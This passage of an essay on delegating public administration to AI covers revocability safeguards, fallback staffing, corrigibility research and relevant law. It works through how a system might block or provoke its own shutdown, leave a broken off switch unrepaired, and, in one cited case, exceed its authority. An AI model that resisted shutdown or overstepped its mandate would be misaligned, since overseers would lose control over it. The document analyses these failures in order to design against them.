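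The invented country could face the second danger quite soon. If its tax office checked returns by hand while large companies used AI to design ways of avoiding tax, the office would fall further behind each year. Criminals might send the benefits office thousands of convincing false claims a day, and honest claimants would wait longer while officers sorted the real claims from the false ones. Courts and elections do little for people if the government they control can't collect taxes or pay benefits. Citizens might then turn to private companies for protection and services, and those companies would be even less accountable to citizens than an AI administrator inside the state would be.

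This argument counts against keeping AI out of government, and against dividing authority so thoroughly that nothing gets done. It gives less support to putting one system in charge of everything, because a tax office can have excellent AI without controlling the benefits office, its own audits or the court that hears appeals against it. The country can also match its checks to what is at stake. The AI could approve an ordinary building permit within a minute, while a change to its configuration would need approval from both the ministry and the board. In an emergency, such as a surge in false claims, the ministry could make a change alone, but the change would lapse after ten days unless the board agreed to it.

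## Keeping the delegation revocable

A country can return to the AI system's previous configuration when an emergency change lapses after ten days, but if it withdraws a whole delegation after ten years, the earlier way of running the administration may no longer exist.

Taking authority back depends on three things. Parliament has the *legal right* to do so if it can end the delegation by a vote. The government has the *technical ability* if the system stops when ordered to. The country has the *practical ability* if people, or another system, can then do the work well enough. Canada's government was legally free to abandon its Phoenix payroll software and could have turned it off, but it had no other way to pay its staff. A minister may also be able to switch a system off but have no legal right to, for example because a statute requires the system to decide every claim within five days.

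An off switch by itself secures only the technical ability to revoke the delegation. Suppose the minister in the invented country switches the system off on a Monday morning, five years after it took over. Only 328 officers remain, so by Friday evening 33,600 people are waiting. She will be under great pressure to switch it on again, even if nobody has found the fault that worried her. The supplier can predict this, so it has little reason to fear the switch.

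### Limits on scope and time

A *limited mandate* lists the tasks the system may perform, the data it may use and the money it may commit, and it forbids everything else. This limits how much of government would need a substitute if the delegation were revoked. The drawback is that useful new applications have to wait for approval. Mandates usually fail because they grow, as the invented country's did through a series of sensible requests. Parliament could counter this by requiring each request to include a list of the powers the system already has and an estimate of how many people it would take to take over all of them.

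A *sunset clause* ends an authority on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This shifts the task of assembling a majority from the people who want to end a delegation to the people who want to keep it. Renewal reviews take up parliamentary time, and a supplier will probably charge more for a contract that might end.

Legislatures often renew expiring powers almost automatically. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress set an end date for 16 surveillance powers, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. But in 2020 it let three such powers lapse because it could not agree on terms, and investigators carried on using other powers. In 1976, Colorado passed a law that set end dates for its regulatory agencies. Dozens of states copied it, but several later dropped or suspended their versions, partly because reviewing the agencies took a lot of work and closed few important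 ones.

A sunset clause may even weaken a country's parliament if the country has no substitute for the system. If benefit payments will stop when the mandate expires, members of parliament will accept almost any terms for renewing it, much as in the budget votes that Romer and Rosenthal studied.

A participant in an online forum has proposed a far more ambitious use of the same device. An AI "guardian" would serve as a branch of a new world government for a fixed term, after which humanity could choose a different model or end the arrangement. Another participant saw an advantage in a model that does not change while in office, because power could not gradually corrupt it. But a fixed model would also keep any mistaken values it started with, and its knowledge would go out of date.

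The larger difficulty is ending the guardian's term. Its job would be to protect people from catastrophic technologies, so voters who dismissed it would immediately lose that protection unless they had built a replacement. Someone would also have to enforce their decision, and under a world government voters would have no outside power to appeal to. The participant had asked a chatbot whether a more capable successor would accept the role, and it answered that it would regard itself as temporary and work to make itself unnecessary. That answer is weak evidence of how a different model would behave after years in office.

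*Staged expansion* gives the system more work only after it has passed tests at the previous stage. The invented country could start the system on a quarter of its benefit cases and add more only after officers have proved they can take those cases back. Waiting does harm if the system is better than the officers. The system prevents 200 errors a day with a quarter of the cases and would prevent 800 with all of them, so each year at the first stage allows 150,000 avoidable errors.

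Governments are most likely to skip stages during a crisis. In Peterson's model, temporary pressure to cut costs or delays leads a government to install more AI than its safeguards can handle. A later democratic government makes some repairs but stops when further repair no longer seems worthwhile, leaving the country with a riskier arrangement than it would have chosen from scratch. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that any expansion during an emergency should have its own end date.

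### People who can still do the work

Keeping experienced officers is the most direct way to preserve the practical ability to do without the system, and also the most expensive. Officers who only watch the system may lose their skills, so they need to decide some real cases without it. Cutting their jobs also looks like an obvious saving in a year when the system has kept running and nobody has needed them.

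Regular exercises show whether the officers could take over from the system. The US Navy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars, and resumed about a decade later, partly because of concern that an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation. A benefits ministry could switch off the system in one region for two weeks every year. Claimants there would get slower and less accurate decisions, and some would reasonably ask why they should accept this for the sake of a drill.

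An exercise can also give false comfort. If the ministry announces it months ahead, picks a quiet fortnight and brings in its best officers from other regions, the result will be a poor guide to how officers would cope with an unexpected failure in January. Officers must also work without the system's summaries, or the exercise will test only whether they can sign decisions.

### Records, suppliers and switches

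A contract clause giving the public ownership of the data is not enough. The ministry also needs copies of the case files, the reasons for past decisions and every version of the system's instructions, in a form that people can read without the supplier's software. It has to keep the officers' manual up to date as well. This costs money every year, and even complete records can be useless. A cheap way to test them is to give 100 files to officers who have never seen them and count how many they can decide.

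A ministry can keep its supplier replaceable by running a second supplier's system alongside the first, at 1.25 million a year in the earlier example, and occasionally letting it take over. This protects the ministry against high prices and a supplier's bankruptcy, but not against a fault in the underlying model if both systems rely on the same one. It also doesn't reduce the country's dependence on AI in general, because one AI system only replaces another.

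Several bodies can share control of the shutdown switch in different ways. Suppose three bodies judge independently, and each recognises a real emergency 90 percent of the time and has a 2 percent chance in any year of stopping the system for a bad reason.

| Who can stop the system | Emergencies in which nobody stops it | Chance of a mistaken stop in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 0.1% | 5.9% |
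| Only all three together | 27% | Almost none |

It is therefore sensible to let any one of the three bodies stop the system, provided that a mistaken stop does little damage. The stop could expire after ten days unless a second body agrees to extend it. Existing payments could continue during the stop, with no new refusals. The arrangement fails if the three bodies don't judge independently, for example because they all learn about emergencies from the system's reports.

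### A test for the invented country

These safeguards matter only if they work together, so the country needs to test them as a whole, with questions whose answers are specific enough to check.

| Question | An answer that passes | An answer that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Who can withdraw the authority? | Parliament for good, by simple majority, and the minister, the audit office or the tribunal for ten days | Only the ministry that depends on the system |
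| How fast does the system stop? | Within an hour, while existing payments continue | As soon as practicable |
| What service must manual operation reach? | Every urgent claim from the first day, and 6,500 cases a day within 30 working days | An acceptable service |
| When did officers last show that they could do it? | In one of the five regions, within the past 12 months | When the ministry wrote the plan |

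The ministry arrives at the figure of 6,500 by deciding which cases can wait. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 daily cases are urgent, such as new claims from people with no other income, and the other 7,000 are routine reviews of people who already receive a benefit. In manual operation the ministry doubles the time between routine reviews, which reduces them to 3,500 a day. Some people will receive the wrong amount for longer, but nobody will be left without an income because of a shortage of officers.

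At the old pace of ten cases a day per officer, 6,500 cases a day require 650 people. The country keeps a minimum staff of 400 and a reserve of 300 former officers in other public jobs, who practise for two weeks a year and can return within 30 working days. If the system stops without warning, the 400 can decide all 3,000 urgent cases and 1,000 routine ones each day from the first day. During the 30 days, a backlog of 75,000 routine cases builds up. The full 700 can then decide 7,000 cases a day, 500 more than come in, so they clear the backlog in 150 working days, or about seven months.

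The 400 officers cost 24 million a year, 40 percent of the old wage bill. After also paying for the reserve's practice, the second supplier and the audit team, the ministry still keeps roughly half of what automation first saved it.

The officers can also do useful work in normal times. Suppose they replace the 50 reviewers and spend one day a week deciding ordinary cases without the system and four days reviewing its decisions. They would decide 800 cases a day and, at their 10 percent error rate, get 80 wrong. The system would get 184 of the remaining 9,200 wrong, but the officers could properly review 5,120 of those cases and catch about 82 of its errors. About 182 mistakes a day would remain, compared with 187 when the system decided everything and 50 people checked it, so on these assumptions the fallback costs money but does not reduce accuracy.

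A two-week exercise could still show that the plan provides too few people, which the ministry would otherwise discover in a real emergency. Officers might decide only eight cases a day because the law has become more complicated since they last did the work full time. At that rate, 700 people would decide 5,600 cases a day and the country would fail its test. It would need 813 people to pass.

The budget also needs a fallback. Each year, a small team could draft a different department's budget without the system, so that some people always know how. If nobody can do this, parliament's only alternative to the system's plan is last year's budget.

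### Designing a system that accepts correction

The test assumes that the system stops within an hour of being ordered to. Researchers who study corrigibility have asked how to design an AI that would obey such an order even if its aims gave it a reason to resist.

*Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, established the term and sets out four requirements. The system should tolerate attempts to correct or stop it. It should not deceive or manipulate the people responsible for it. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report the fault. When it changes itself or builds other systems, it should preserve people's ability to correct it.

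An obvious approach is to make the system indifferent to shutdown. Suppose it expects to do 10 units of good if it runs for another year and none if it stops, and there is a 50 percent chance that parliament will stop it. On average, it expects to do 5 units of good. If it could block the shutdown by giving up 1 unit, it would expect 9, so it has a reason to block it. If its designers instead assigned shutdown a value of 20, it would gain by provoking parliament into stopping it, perhaps by making an alarming mistake.

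Designers could add enough compensation to make shutdown worth exactly as much to the system as continuing. If the system expects a value of 10 either way, it has no reason to block the switch or to provoke anyone into using it. But suppose the switch breaks and repairing it would reduce that value to 9.9. The system would then leave it broken. It also has no reason to prepare for shutdown, because good handover notes for the officers would make a shutdown less harmful but reduce the compensation by the same amount. Soares and his co-authors concluded that none of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

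The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a system with *incomplete preferences*. A person may be unable to rank a career in law against one in music, and still be unable to if the law career paid an extra 100 a year. If she were indifferent between the two, the extra money would make her choose law. Thornley wants a system to lack a preference in this way between stopping early and stopping late, while still preferring better results to worse ones for any given stopping time.

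Suppose parliament may stop the system after one year or after five, and the system can spend 1 to make the early date less likely:

| | If it stops after one year | If it stops after five years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| It accepts the decision | 10 (50% likely) | 50 (50% likely) | 30 |
| It resists | 9 (10% likely) | 49 (90% likely) | 45 |

A system that maximises its average result will resist being stopped. Thornley's system compares results only when the stopping time is the same. At either stopping time, resisting leaves it worse off, with 9 instead of 10 or 49 instead of 50, so it doesn't resist. With this design, nobody has to calculate the right compensation.

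The argument applies only if the system must give up something, however small, to resist shutdown. By the same reasoning, the system would not give up anything to repair a broken shutdown switch unless repairs were part of its task. In 2024 Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in small grid worlds to behave roughly as the theory requires, but training a system that plans a budget is very different.

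Aran Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), ranks a system's aims in strict order: deference to people, keeping the off switch usable, honesty, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, the task itself. No benefit from the task, however large, can outweigh deference under this ranking, whereas a large enough benefit could outweigh a fixed allowance for human control in the off-switch game. Nayebi's guarantees depend on how accurately the system has learned these aims. He also proves that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary system that someone has tampered with will stay corrigible.

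As of late 2026, nobody has publicly shown that any of these designs works reliably in the large language models that governments are buying. AI companies rely mainly on written principles, training and tests. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that a model developed this way can still exceed its authority, and that testers can notice this before release. A government should therefore be able to cut off the system's access to payments and records without its cooperation. Even a perfectly corrigible system would leave the country short of officers, though it might help to train them.

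### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closer than any other law to requiring an off switch. Its Article 14 obliges providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in operation, in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar means that halts it in a safe state, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Reversing an output affects only a single case, while the stop button makes it technically possible to end a delegation. But Article 14 does not oblige a ministry to keep anyone who could do the work afterwards.

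The Act treats systems that decide who is eligible for essential public benefits as high-risk, but these duties do not yet apply to them. The AI Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The date for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices is now 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Systems already on the market have a grace period, and the Omnibus clarified the scope of that period, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The original Act gave providers and public authorities until August 2030 to bring such systems into line. A ministry could therefore come to depend on a system before the law requires that system to have a stop button.

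Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A national law can authorise such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards, and a benefits office would probably rely on such a law. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so Article 22 may still apply when an officer signs a decision without reading the file.

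Article 22 secures human review of individual cases, which might also keep a few officers in practice. If people asked for a review in 5 percent of the invented country's 10,000 daily cases and each review took half an hour, the ministry would need 31 reviewers, far fewer than the 400 in its fallback plan.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds most federal departments, goes slightly further. It sorts systems into four levels of impact and requires a person to make the final decision at the top two. This requirement concerns single cases too, but the original 2019 version also required contingency plans or backup systems at those levels in case the automated system became unavailable. That is a step towards practical revocability, although a plan does not prove that people can carry it out. The directive is also an internal instruction that the government can change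 without parliament.

#### Estonia's agent codes

Estonia has planned official identities for AI agents, mainly those that act for private people and companies. In June 2026 its prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed a system under which an agent would have narrow, auditable powers. It might, for example, be allowed only to view data, prepare a document or spend up to a set limit, according to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). Ilves (2026), in *Built for Delegation*, says the plan extends the system Estonians already use to delegate authority to one another and would not currently give agents legal personhood.

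The plan has since shrunk. The project's leader said that agents would not receive personal identification codes and that the person an agent acts for would remain responsible, according to ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes*. Under the bill, people could choose to register one "agent code" each, so that information systems can distinguish each person from the software acting for them. Companies will have to wait for this option. The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November, according to Teige's *Estonia's Code for AI* (2026).

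Critics think the government is legislating too early. Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital state, called the draft dangerous, according to ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous*. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, said that registration achieves nothing unless agents also get a way to prove their identity that is as secure as the national ID card. This also affects revocability, because cancelling an agent's code will not lock it out if someone lets it log in with her own credentials. The minister responsible, Liina Vahtras, replied that the technical work is under way in parallel, and that the state can abandon the scheme with little loss if it fails.

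Meelis Kull, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Tartu, supports identification codes for agents but told ERR News that people must be able to revoke an agent's authorisation. If the final system allows this, Estonians could withdraw authority from their own agents. The system would not help the state withdraw authority from an AI administrator, although a ministry could use the same kind of narrow permissions to limit its own AI's mandate.

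### Sabotage by the next government

If one government can easily withdraw a delegation, so can its successor, perhaps for bad reasons. For example, a new government in the invented country might dislike the benefits themselves and switch off a system that works well, hoping that delays will make the benefits unpopular.

Fallback capacity is a good defence against a hostile government that switches off the system to stop benefits. If 400 officers can take over every urgent claim the same day, the benefits continue, and the government would have to change the law in public to end them. Without a fallback, it could halt all new claims with one order.

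Governments can also damage a policy while leaving the system that runs it in place. In 2017, after failing to get Congress to repeal the previous president's health insurance law, Donald Trump's administration cut the budget for advertising the law's insurance marketplaces by 90 percent, arguing that the advertising was ineffective. A system that nobody can remove would not prevent such cuts. It might even help a hostile government, which could keep the system, change its instructions and, as Peterson warns, learn which harmful actions pass the existing checks. A democratic government that fears its successor therefore has a reason to keep the system easy to dismantle.

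Some policies need time to work, and people plan their lives around them. A country can allow for this by making the system quick to stop temporarily but slow to withdraw permanently. Any one of the three bodies could stop the system for ten days, but parliament would have to vote twice, six months apart, to end the delegation for good. The delay would give officers time to return and voters time to object. It would also keep a system that most members of parliament want to remove in place for six more months, so the ten-day stop would need to be renewable.

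A government that wanted to make the delegation permanent could leave every legal right to end it intact and dismiss the 400 fallback officers, on the grounds that this would save 24 million a year. Parliament could guard against this with a rule that the system's authority begins to shrink, region by region, if officers have not passed one of the exercises in the past two years. The government could repeal that rule, but it would have to do so openly, while there were still officers who could take over.
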